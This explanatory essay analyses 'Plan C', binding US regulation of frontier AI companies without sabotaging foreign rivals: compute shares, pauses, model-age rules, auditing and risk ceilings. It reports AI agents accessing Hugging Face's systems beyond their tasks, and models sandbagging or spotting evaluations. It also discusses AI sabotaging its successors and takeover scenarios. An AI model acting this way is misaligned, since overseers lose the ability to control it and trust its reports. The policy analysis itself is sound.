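# Plan C for AI takeover risk: regulating AI companies at home without sabotaging foreign rivals

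## What Plan C is and how it differs from the other plans

Under Plan C, a national government (in most discussions, the United States) puts binding safety rules on its leading AI companies to reduce the risk that humans lose control of very powerful AI. The rules slow the companies only as far as foreign competition allows, and the government does not try to disable foreign projects. The name comes from a lettered list of strategies by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Plan A on that list is a slowdown under an international agreement, and Plan D is an all-out race.

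Plan C addresses the risk of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people wanted, gain control that humans cannot take back. Suppose a company lets thousands of copies of a model run its research and guard its computers, and the copies begin to hide some of their work. The staff may notice in time to switch them off, but if the copies already run on machines that nobody can reach or shut down, that is a takeover. In *AI 2040*, a policy scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, Thomas Larsen and five co-authors write that they do not expect humans to keep effective control of superintelligent AI if the present race continues. They also fear AI that obeys perfectly and so gives a tiny group, or one person, the means to rule everyone else. Plan C could prevent a takeover without reducing this second danger.

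Much of the argument concerns takeoff, the short period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Forecasters usually measure takeoff from a milestone they call the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, defines this milestone as the full automation of coding. A researcher could describe a new training method in a paragraph, and the system would write, test and debug the code without an engineer.

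From then on each generation of AI helps to build the next, and the pace can pick up quickly. Ryuta Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a summary for the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, gives the scenario's figures for an unrestrained race. The automated coder arrives in early 2030, when AI software research moves five times as fast as it does today. The multiple rises to 25 by the middle of that year, 250 late in the year, and 10,000 when superintelligence arrives in early 2031. At a multiple of 250, one month of research equals about two decades at the present pace. The figures are fictional, and nobody has observed speeds like the larger ones, but the possibility of such speeds is why people argue so hard over a delay of two or three months.

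The word "takeoff" also has a narrower meaning. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the AI Futures Project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, it means the moment when AI research becomes fully automated. A takeoff date in one text may therefore mark only an early point in the period that another text calls takeoff.

A lead is the time a follower would need, at its current speed, to reach the leader's present capability. If a Chinese company would need six months to match an American company's best current model, the American lead is six months. The American company can use up that lead by slowing down, or by moving researchers and computing power ("compute") from work that makes models more capable to work that makes them safer. If it stops improving its models for four months while the follower keeps its pace, its lead shrinks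 to two months.

Companies that plan to use up their lead over rivals have a reason to do it late. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, points out that a company on the brink of superintelligence can use its most advanced systems for alignment research, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want. Alexander calls this dangerous, which makes sense because the systems used for the research are the ones whose goals are in doubt.

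### The letters before AI 2040

Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, defined the four plan letters as the group had been using them internally. The post describes Washington as of 2025.

Plan A was an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow takeoff, with enough checking that each side could be sure the other was not secretly training stronger models. Plan B assumed a US government that took the problem seriously but had no strong agreement to rely on. The government would build a lead of at least a year and use it for alignment research by AI systems. It would work with AI projects that were willing to coordinate and sabotage those that were not, such as Chinese ones. Marsh also called this plan "Burn the lead".

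In Marsh's Plan C, the government plays almost no role. Companies race, and the leading company worries somewhat about alignment. It gathers as much compute and power as it can to move faster now and buy time for alignment work later. Plan D differs mainly in that the leading company does not worry about alignment, though a handful of its employees work on the risks anyway.

In this scheme, a government that recognized the danger could sign a treaty or fight China's projects, but no plan covered a government that regulates its own companies and leaves China's alone. Marsh treated Plans C and D together as worlds without government oversight, in which some company rushes ahead to misaligned superintelligence.

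### The plans in AI 2040

The scenario AI 2040 centers on a choice that the United States faces in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, defines the options in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. The table follows Hamamoto's summary of those definitions. Its last column gives Lifland's median estimates of how long takeoff would last if the country attempted each plan from early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from the automated coder to AI that is capable of taking over.

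| Plan | What happens | Stance toward China | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | An international deal slows development and opens almost all AI research to view | Agreement with mutual inspection | About 6 years |
| B, sabotage | The US damages Chinese projects to widen its lead, then spends the lead on safety | Cyber or physical attack | About 2 years (cyber) or 3 years (physical) |
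| C+, domestic regulation | Government rules slow American companies by at least two months | Competition, including measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years |
| C, company-led slowdown | The leading company slows by at least a month, with no domestic regulation | Competition | About 1.1 years |
| D, race | Companies run at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | Competition | About 1 year |
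| S, indefinite halt | Progress at the frontier stops for at least a few years | Agreement | No estimate |

Lifland expresses little confidence in the exact figures, and the gap between 1.1 and 1.5 years is too small to rely on. The authors care about the gap between Plan A and all the other plans. Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

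Plans A and S both need China's consent. China would have to agree to more under Plan S, since in the scenario the world bans research into better algorithms and only existing models keep running. The US government could attempt any of the other plans alone. Plan B differs from Plan C+ at home as well as abroad. In the scenario's version of Plan B, the president merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the major American companies into one project under presidential control, while regulation under Plan C+ can leave the companies separate and private.

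A law puts a country in C+ only if it slows AI development by at least two months, and many AI laws would not slow it at all. In AI 2040's chapter for 2027, for example, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act, and the situation stays much as it was. A country with only that law is still in Plan D, or in plain C if its leading company chooses to slow down. A rule that delays companies by ten weeks and one that delays them by a year both belong to C+, though they would give safety researchers very different amounts of time.

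"Plan C" has changed its meaning, and the nicknames have moved too. The AI 2040 website now calls Plan C "Burn the Lead" and Plan B "Fight China". Alexander uses "Plan C" in a third, much broader sense, for the family of strategies for a world that fails to agree on a global pause, which includes B, C+, C and part of D. The central actors in his version are companies that care about alignment and agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasts. Readers of the late 2026 debates therefore have to check which meaning a writer intends. From here on, Plan C means domestic regulation without sabotage, which AI 2040 labels C+, and "company-led slowdown" means what AI 2040 calls plain C.

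A law can give the leading American company more time to pause than it would have acting alone. Suppose the company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. Alone, it can stop for a month before it loses first place. If a law stops every American company at once, it can stop for six months before the Chinese company catches up. Alexander's group of cautious companies could get part of the way there by agreement, but only if every company near the front joined, whereas a law would apply to companies that didn't want to join.

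The AI Futures Project has since moved closer to this idea. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The following week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, used "pacing" to mean moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction, and proposed ways to do it in the United States alone. AI 2040 had put the international deal before any serious domestic regulation, but the new post says it may be good to start at home and widen the arrangement later. Lifland and colleagues say they spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and hope to have something sturdier in a few months.

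That ordering makes it hard to tell Plan C from Plan A. The same American law could be the first stage of an international slowdown or the only slowdown that ever happens, depending on whether China later agrees to a deal that both sides can verify.

### How the slowdown goes in the scenario

AI 2040 includes a short story for each plan it rejects. In Hamamoto's account, the Plan C story begins with a president who promises strong regulation and spends a year in talks with company heads, China and other governments. A group of middle powers (Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea) pushes hard for a deal. They want to prevent an intelligence explosion, the runaway stage in which AI rapidly improves AI, and to be able to run their own frontier projects.

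The talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its datacenters. In the Plan A story, the two governments overcome this obstacle. They declare their large holdings of chips, send inspectors to each other's sites, and pause new training runs while existing models continue to serve customers. The two countries trust each other no more under Plan A than under Plan C, and they accept inspection because they lack that trust.

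In *AI 2040*, there is no deal, and the leading American company reluctantly pauses just short of full automation. Its competitors catch up and China draws closer. The companies then offer to put 20% of their compute into safety research, telling the president they can still "move comfortably faster than China." AI resumes building better AI. *AI 2040* then refers readers to the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* (2025), an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues that also has a "race" ending.

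How the 20% offer affects a company's lead depends on how fast the company was moving relative to its Chinese rival. Suppose, as a simplification, that progress is proportional to the compute spent on capability. Giving up a fifth of that compute would then slow a company to 80% of its old pace. If it had been moving at the same speed as its rival, its lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month, so a six-month lead would last two and a half years. If it had been moving more than 1.25 times as fast, its lead would keep growing, because 1.25 times 0.8 is 1. The companies in the story say they would remain comfortably faster, in which case the offer would not shrink their lead. If they are wrong about China's speed, the president has accepted more risk than the offer suggested.

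The authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan." They argue that a few extra months would not be enough, because the companies' safety researchers would still be few, short of time and overconfident in their results. Their own estimates of how dangerous the outcome would be vary widely.

The story differs from Plan C as defined here because, in Hamamoto's account, the president promises regulation but no law compels the pause. One company stops, and its American competitors use the time to catch up. A rule binding on all of them would prevent that, but the pressure from China would remain, and so would the temptation to accept an offer like the 20% one. The pause in the story therefore fails partly because it is led by a company, so its failure is only partial evidence against domestic regulation.

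### Where competition ends and sabotage begins

Plan C allows a government to compete with China while it regulates at home, but unlike Plan B, it excludes sabotage. Sabotage means deliberately disabling or damaging a foreign AI project, whether by cyberattack, by tampering with its supplies or by physical force. Export controls don't count as sabotage because they restrict what a country's own companies, and those of cooperating allies, may sell abroad, and take away nothing that a Chinese datacenter already has.

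Writers with different aims draw the same line between export controls and sabotage. Lifland's supplement lists export controls among the measures that go with C+ and reserves Plan B for sabotage. CAIS AF, the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, promotes a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that separates deterrence from nonproliferation. Deterrence includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten preventive sabotage in response to any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. CAIS AF's recommendations to the US government place control of the chip supply chain under nonproliferation. Anthropic, which has a stake because it competes with Chinese AI companies, argues for tighter limits on China's access to compute so that America doesn't help a rival catch up, without calling for an attack on anyone.

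Export controls and sabotage are worth distinguishing because they go wrong in different ways, even though their effects can be similar. A control that keeps a million chips out of China might delay its companies more than a cyberattack on a single datacenter would, and officials in Beijing may see both as parts of one campaign to hold their country back. But Marsh, who is unsure about both policies, worries that preparing for sabotage could lead China to harden its datacenters, or even to strike first and start a war. The worries about export controls are smuggling, which makes a later agreement harder to verify, and a stronger push by China to make its own chips. Those harms are real, but they build up over years and leave time to change course.

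Some cases are borderline. If the United States refuses to ship a chip, that is an export control, but shipping it with a hidden fault that ruins the buyer's training runs is supply-chain sabotage. Guarding American models against theft counts as competition because it only denies rivals something they were never offered.

Plan C also permits domestic rules, although they too can slow China down. Chinese companies improve their models partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies develop less capable models, Chinese companies have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal.

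## The case for legal limits on how fast domestic companies advance

AI companies are handing more of their research to AI, and the people in charge may soon be unable to check the work as fast as it gets done. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. His personal guess was a 50% chance that they automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Human researchers now act as managers of AI employees. After full automation, Kokotajlo said, they would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on explanations written by those AIs.

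*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorization. Kokotajlo said that about a thousand agents took part, that they knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks, and that they had apparently had reasonable scores on alignment tests. One incident is weak evidence of how common such behavior is, but it is better evidence that a model can do well on today's alignment tests and still do something its developer never asked for. A company that lets such models train their successors is relying on those tests.

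The heads of the leading companies say they agree that speed is dangerous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all endorsed "pacing the frontier," but Kokotajlo thinks none of them has meaningfully done it, so he wants the government to intervene. A law would slow all the companies at once, so none would fall behind domestic rivals by holding back.

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that a policy can slow AI development in only two ways. It can cut one of the inputs, such as compute or the labor of human and automated researchers, or it can require safeguards that make companies use those inputs less efficiently. A government can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe. Lifland and colleagues also see a political advantage in rules about compute. Such a rule applies equally to every frontier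 company, so an administration can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. If a company bribes officials to ignore a violation, investigators can prove the violation more easily than they could prove that a risk assessor was biased.

Support for slowing down has grown faster than agreement on how to do it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first. Lifland and colleagues propose three rules that don't require judging whether a model is safe: a pause, fixed shares of compute, and a minimum age for the models that help with research. They would normally start with the pause, the simplest of the three, and then move to one of the other two. They would eventually like a legal ceiling on risk as well.

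### A temporary pause

A pause would forbid companies from improving their most capable models, including the ones they keep for internal use. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing it by requiring companies to spend 100% of their compute on external inference, which means running existing models for outside customers. People could keep using their existing chatbots and coding tools, and the companies would keep earning money. Any chip without a customer would sit idle. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, so a company that obeyed the rule could not do it.

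Some progress would continue during a pause. A company could stockpile training data for when training resumed, for instance by having its best model write out millions of solved problems. Its engineers could also find more efficient ways to run existing models, which would let the same chips do more once the pause ended. But much safety research needs compute, so a strict pause would stop it too. An exception for safety research would require the regulator to decide which experiments qualified. Lifland and colleagues would include an exception if they could find a workable one.

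Delaying one large training run would achieve much less than a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. If other research continued, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two or three days later in the group's modeling, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers could spend the six weeks improving the run's design, which would offset part of the delay.

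A June 2026 essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, objects that pauses do not gain the most time at the capability levels where time is most valuable. It instead recommends layered limits on research compute that adjust to circumstances, and a tax on deployment above a certain capability. The objection is a good one if the pause comes before models can help much with alignment research. New chips also accumulate during a pause. Kokotajlo made a similar point about international deals in a July interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), saying that if a deal broke down, companies might start racing again with ten or even a hundred times the compute. Far less compute would accumulate during a domestic pause of a few months.

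The AI Futures Project has nevertheless moved toward supporting a pause. In August it treated a pause as a stopgap that a government might skip if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away. By December Lifland wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. A pause made for that reason doesn't have to come when it would help researchers most. But if talks with China failed, the United States would have given up part of its lead while its models were still comparatively weak.

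### Shares of compute

The second rule lets companies keep training, but with far fewer chips. In Lifland and colleagues' example, at least 70% of a company's compute must go to external inference and at least 25% to transparent safety compute, meaning safety research that the company has to publish. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

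The example in this table is a company with 1 million chips that now uses half of them for capability research. The split of the other half is invented.

| Use | Chips now | Chips under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 480,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety research | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Capability research | 500,000 | 50,000 |

Capability research loses 450,000 chips. Customers get 220,000 of them, which should bring prices down, and safety researchers get the other 230,000.

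If the company lost nine-tenths of its research chips, its progress would probably slow by less than nine-tenths, because researchers would use the remaining chips for their best ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If labor stayed the same, a tenth of the compute would give 0.1^0.45, or about 35% of the old pace. But AIs that do research also run on chips, and if the cut reduced labor to a tenth as well, the pace would fall to 10%.

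Some of the safety work would also make models more capable. Lifland and colleagues assume that this leakage is worth another 5% of compute, which gives the company the equivalent of 100,000 research chips. By the same formula, it would then advance at between 20% and 48% of its original pace. The company could also keep buying chips. If the number it owned doubled every year, its 5% would pass today's 500,000 research chips in a little over three years. To hold research compute flat, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage.

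Tadepalli also gives a reason to think compute is the right thing to limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli replies that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. That adjustment is based on Anthropic's incentives, so it is weaker evidence than a record of the company's compute would be.

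Kokotajlo's proposal to the Senate was similar but looser. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their compute for AI research, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. The freed chips could go to beneficial products, safety research and lower prices. At 10%, the company in the table would keep 100,000 research chips. Kokotajlo said that if the companies had really slowed down, the trend lines of their progress toward automated research should bend downward. Senators at the hearing split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, Liu reports. In an August interview with Lawfare (2026), a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo had argued that a good domestic version would make a deal with China more likely.

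The AI Futures Project has not settled on a number for the research share. Its examples include 20% in Kokotajlo's July interview, 5% in the August post, 10% before the Senate, and the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean modeled in November.

### Why the safety work has to be public

A company that must devote a quarter of its compute to safety has a reason to label ordinary research as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to catch it. The company knows far more about its own experiments than the regulator does, and many projects serve both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may lower some risks, but it also improves the product.

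If a company has to publish the work it does on its safety chips, it has less to gain from using them to find a faster way to train models, because it would pay for all of the compute and its competitors would get the method free. Auditors then only have to check that the company published the work, which is much easier than working out what the work was for.

Requiring publication could, however, make the safety research less useful. The most relevant experiments would use the company's production code and newest algorithms, but the company won't want to use them in a project if it has to release them. It might study an older system instead, and the findings might not apply to newer ones. Lifland and colleagues suggest publishing all results, and all code except categories approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask auditors for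 permission to keep more code private, case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any capability advance.

That last condition is awkward under Plan C, because Chinese companies can read the publications too. Lifland and colleagues worry about the same problem on a larger scale. They would open up all AI research under an international deal, but at home they ask for openness only about safety work.

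The safety share would start at about 5% because nobody has tried this before. Even if the company used all of that compute for capability work, it would gain only 50,000 chips in the example. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to be improving safety without adding much capability, and then raise the share to around 25%. During the trial, though, the shares would not tightly limit capability research. If 5% goes to safety and 70% to customers, the company can still spend 25% on capability research. To hold that to 5%, the government would have to raise the customer share to 90%.

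Lifland and colleagues regard one alternative to publication as competitive. Companies would keep their safety work private, and auditors would verify that it was safety work and estimate how much each company would gain by using the findings in its main models. The government would set the required share according to that gain. This brings back the problem that publication avoids, but it lets safety researchers work on the real systems.

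### Closing the back doors

Companies could use the customer share to get around the limit. A company might have an outside firm pay to use its model, generate practice problems or graded answers, and send them back as training data. That compute would officially count as external inference. The company could also train on logs of ordinary customers' conversations. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else retained from external use.

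If the penalties were harsh, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the shares. The authors would prefer to add government or third-party auditors with the access of a privileged employee. The auditors would check that the customers were real and that nothing flowed back into training.

Dean and Larsen's website for the November proposal, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), describes how a company would track its compute use. The company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what kind of chip, for how long and with which code or data. It would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, capability research takes 64% of compute before the limit and 19% after it. If the company trains on some of its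 customers' data, the compute that served those customers would also count as capability compute. The August plan would have banned such training.

The November plan is also somewhat more complicated than publication. Companies would release descriptions of a random sample of their other projects, perhaps 30 at a time, and people and AI classifiers would have to separate capability work from the rest. Dean and Larsen admit that capability work is hard to define crisply, so they would count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This makes cheating harder, but it puts a good deal of genuine safety research under the cap.

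They judge the basic version of the system too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could use 21% for research, and one with a 5% cap could use 11%, more than double its limit. A very low cap therefore needs better auditing than a moderate one.

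### Taking the safety chips from customers instead

In the table, all of the new safety chips come from capability research. The economist Li Gan examines that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models a regulator that tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. If the safety chips come from customers, AI advances on its old schedule and people get less service now. If they come from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for the better services of the finished technology. When the finished technology is worth a lot to customers, the regulator in the model should take chips from customers alone. Below a certain value, the regulator should take some from research as well.

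In Gan's baseline, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and shifting resources from customer services to safety work early cuts that to 51%. The best tested rule that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. If this is right, a government could get most of the benefit without slowing AI at all, which would weaken the case for limits on speed. But the model rules out a long slowdown by assumption, because its regulator may not delay any capability past a deadline and has a limited budget for lost services. The result is therefore a better guide to how to fund safety work within a short takeoff than to whether takeoff should be short.

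### Capability tests as a trigger

Limiting research to a fixed share of compute could slow progress a lot one year and very little the next. If researchers found an algorithm four times as efficient, 50,000 chips would do the work that used to take 200,000. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares according to the results. If capabilities rose faster than planned, the government would reduce the share for research.

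One proposal is to use a single combined score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The regulator could focus the score on risky abilities, above all automating AI research, and keep some tests private so that companies couldn't train for them.

A company that wanted to avoid a tighter limit could still train its models to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out an ability it already has. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. But a model might hold back without anyone at the company intending it. Kokotajlo told the Senate that AIs increasingly understand when someone is evaluating them, so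 an auditor can't assume that such a model is trying its hardest.

Compute shares can still work despite some of this gaming, because they apply whatever the score is. A company that fools the test avoids a tighter limit but remains under the existing one. If the law set no limit until a model reached a certain score, a company that fooled the test would face no limit.

### Only older models may help with research

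The third rule restricts which AI models may work on AI research, without limiting a company's chips. Lifland and colleagues' best guess is that a model should have finished training at least nine months before it may conduct or assist such research. Human researchers could continue their work with help from these older models.

The rule has its largest effect when takeoff is fast. In AI 2040's unrestrained race, research goes from five times today's pace to 250 times during 2030. A company limited to nine-month-old models late that year would be working at something like the lower multiple, and since the rule would also have slowed the earlier steps, the 250-fold model probably wouldn't exist yet. If models improve only a little in nine months, researchers lose little by using the older ones, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule too.

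Fixed compute shares, by contrast, add most of their time early, while models are relatively weak. If a share makes every stage of development take three times as long, an early stage that would have taken a year gains two years, while a later stage that would have taken a month gains only two months. Lifland and colleagues consider this a serious defect because they want the added time late in takeoff, when haste is most dangerous. They expect the nine-month rule to allow faster progress than compute shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

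The rule would also let a company sell a new model to the public as soon as it was ready, while making its own researchers wait nine months to use it. Companies now often do the reverse, using their best models internally before anyone outside sees them. Under the rule, outsiders would have months to find a model's faults before it could influence the training of its successor. The wait would also delay the point at which an AI is both capable enough to sabotage the research and in a position to do so, for example by secretly shaping the next model to share its goals.

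One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. Public release would provide some feedback, but customers who use a model to write contracts or debug websites may never put it in the situations it would face when helping to train another model. The commenter also asked when training ends. Companies keep adjusting a model after its main training run. If every adjustment restarts the nine-month wait, a company that fixes a flaw in its research assistant has to stop using it for another nine months. If adjustments never restart the wait, a company can avoid it by gradually turning an old model into a new one.

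A limit based on capability avoids part of this problem. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), which Lifland and Dean posted on the forum LessWrong, allows a version in which researchers may use any model no more capable than the ones the company had trained by a certain date. A company could then repair an old assistant as long as the repair didn't make the assistant more capable. But the rule would depend on capability tests, which companies could game.

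Auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. For example, an engineer who asks the newest model to explain an error message may be working on a training run or on the payroll system. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to tell the difference with some practice. They would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. Auditors would also need to know about all the company's chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland points out that a company could break almost any such rule on unmonitored machines, so even a limit on something other than compute requires verified accounts of how the company uses its compute.

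### How much delay the rules would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They expect a year's delay would most likely be too little to prevent a takeover, and want the government to use the time to set up something more durable.

Lifland has also estimated the effects of a model-age rule with waits much shorter than nine months. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen it. By Lifland's median estimates, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone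 by about two weeks and the second by about four if it lasted throughout takeoff. Both waits delay the later milestone more, as one would expect of a rule that has its largest effect when progress is fast.

These estimates rest on assumptions that favor Amodei's proposal. Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while the proposal covers only significantly more capable models. A company could avoid much of the delay by releasing many upgrades that are each too small to count as significant.

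All of the delay estimates come from complicated models of a process that nobody has yet seen. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, against eight in its own alternative. Changing just one of the 33 can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The difference between a model run with a rule and one without it may vary less than the dates do. Even so, the estimates of a year for the cap and two months for the wait are best read as an indication that the cap is much stronger than the wait at the settings supporters have chosen.

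That doesn't make caps better in general, because a government can lengthen the wait under a model-age rule or loosen a cap. Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as model-age rules or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, since a cap slows companies immediately and a model-age rule has longer-lasting benefits. The advice in August had been to choose only one.

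### When to start

Lifland and colleagues are confident that strict limits should be in force by roughly the time of the automated coder, which they describe as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median estimates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. In August they disagreed about whether to impose strict limits immediately. Some thought doing so would be clearly good, and others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good.

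Starting the limits early adds more time before the automated coder than after it, and may use up some of the lead before the most dangerous period begins. But a government that waits could change its mind in the meantime, or its officials could argue for so long about whether companies had reached the milestone that AI passed more dangerous ones before they agreed.

The whole team agreed that the government should start practicing with moderate limits right away. They most want to try a safety share of 5% to 20%, which would do some good in itself and show which of the publication rules work before anyone has to depend on them.

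## The case for a legal ceiling on risk, judged by outside assessors

Lifland and colleagues would eventually like the law to limit danger itself, because speed is only a rough proxy for it. A company could obey a limit on its research compute and still be dangerous if it used its few remaining chips carelessly, while another could exceed the limit but take excellent precautions. Under the rule they give as an example, each company would have to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, such as an AI takeover. The government would set the number, and each company would decide how to stay under it. They think this would be the best kind of regulation if a government did it well, but it would need more preparation than a speed limit and would be easier to do badly.

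### How the ceiling would work

The government would appoint several outside organizations as risk assessors and make every frontier company give them the access an employee has. Each assessor would forecast the chance that each company's operations lead to disaster during a fixed period, such as the next month. The government would take a weighted average of the forecasts, using the same weights for every company, and compare it with the legal ceiling.

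The assessors have to look ahead because nobody can correct a takeover afterward. They also have to consider everything the company does, including its use of models it never releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies instead of individual models. They give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A California bill that covered models based on training compute would almost certainly have missed it. Some risks, such as poor protection of secret algorithms, have little to do with any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, so their argument supports applying a ceiling to the whole company if there is one, but they don't endorse having a ceiling.

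A company would try to persuade the assessors with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its operations stay below a stated level of risk. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment relies on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. An assessor can challenge a claim directly, for instance by showing that the models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

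Anthropic's ratings are words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely," while a ceiling requires numbers. If one assessor takes "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35% and another takes it to mean 15%, they could agree with every claim and still disagree about whether the company is breaking the law.

CFG, a European think tank, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. The agencies weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harm, and developers have to show that their products are safe enough. For AI, Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States instead set the ceiling at the level of risk it could achieve alone, assuming that China did not regulate adequately. The United States could respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and loosen the ceiling if China sped up. A company could therefore comply while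 taking a risk that almost nobody would call acceptable. Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate China's progress, since that could win them a looser ceiling.

The law may make frequent adjustments to the ceiling difficult. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of an OpenAI proposal, points out that an American agency has to give notice, take comments and justify each change when it rewrites binding requirements. Those steps protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but they could leave the ceiling months behind events in China unless Congress arranged a faster procedure.

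### The monthly allowance

In Lifland and colleagues' example, which uses illustrative numbers, the assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months, from the automated coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the risk of AI takeover at 75% and think regulation could lower it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

Three frontier companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a takeover risk of r, the chance of no takeover is (1 − r)^54. For a total risk of 40%, that chance has to be 60%, so r is 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or about 0.94%. The 75% risk at full speed works out to about 2.5% per company-month, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by a little over 60%.

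But 18 months is the length of an unregulated takeoff. A ceiling that made companies more careful would probably also slow them down, so there would be more months in which something could go wrong. If takeoff lasted 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and keeping the total risk at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% per company-month. If the government left the ceiling at 0.94% and every company used its full allowance, the total risk would be 57%.

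The number of companies matters too, as the table shows for a total risk of 40%.

| Frontier companies | Length of takeoff | Company-months | Monthly allowance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 18 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 18 months | 54 | 0.94% |
| 4 | 18 months | 72 | 0.71% |
| 3 | 30 months | 90 | 0.57% |

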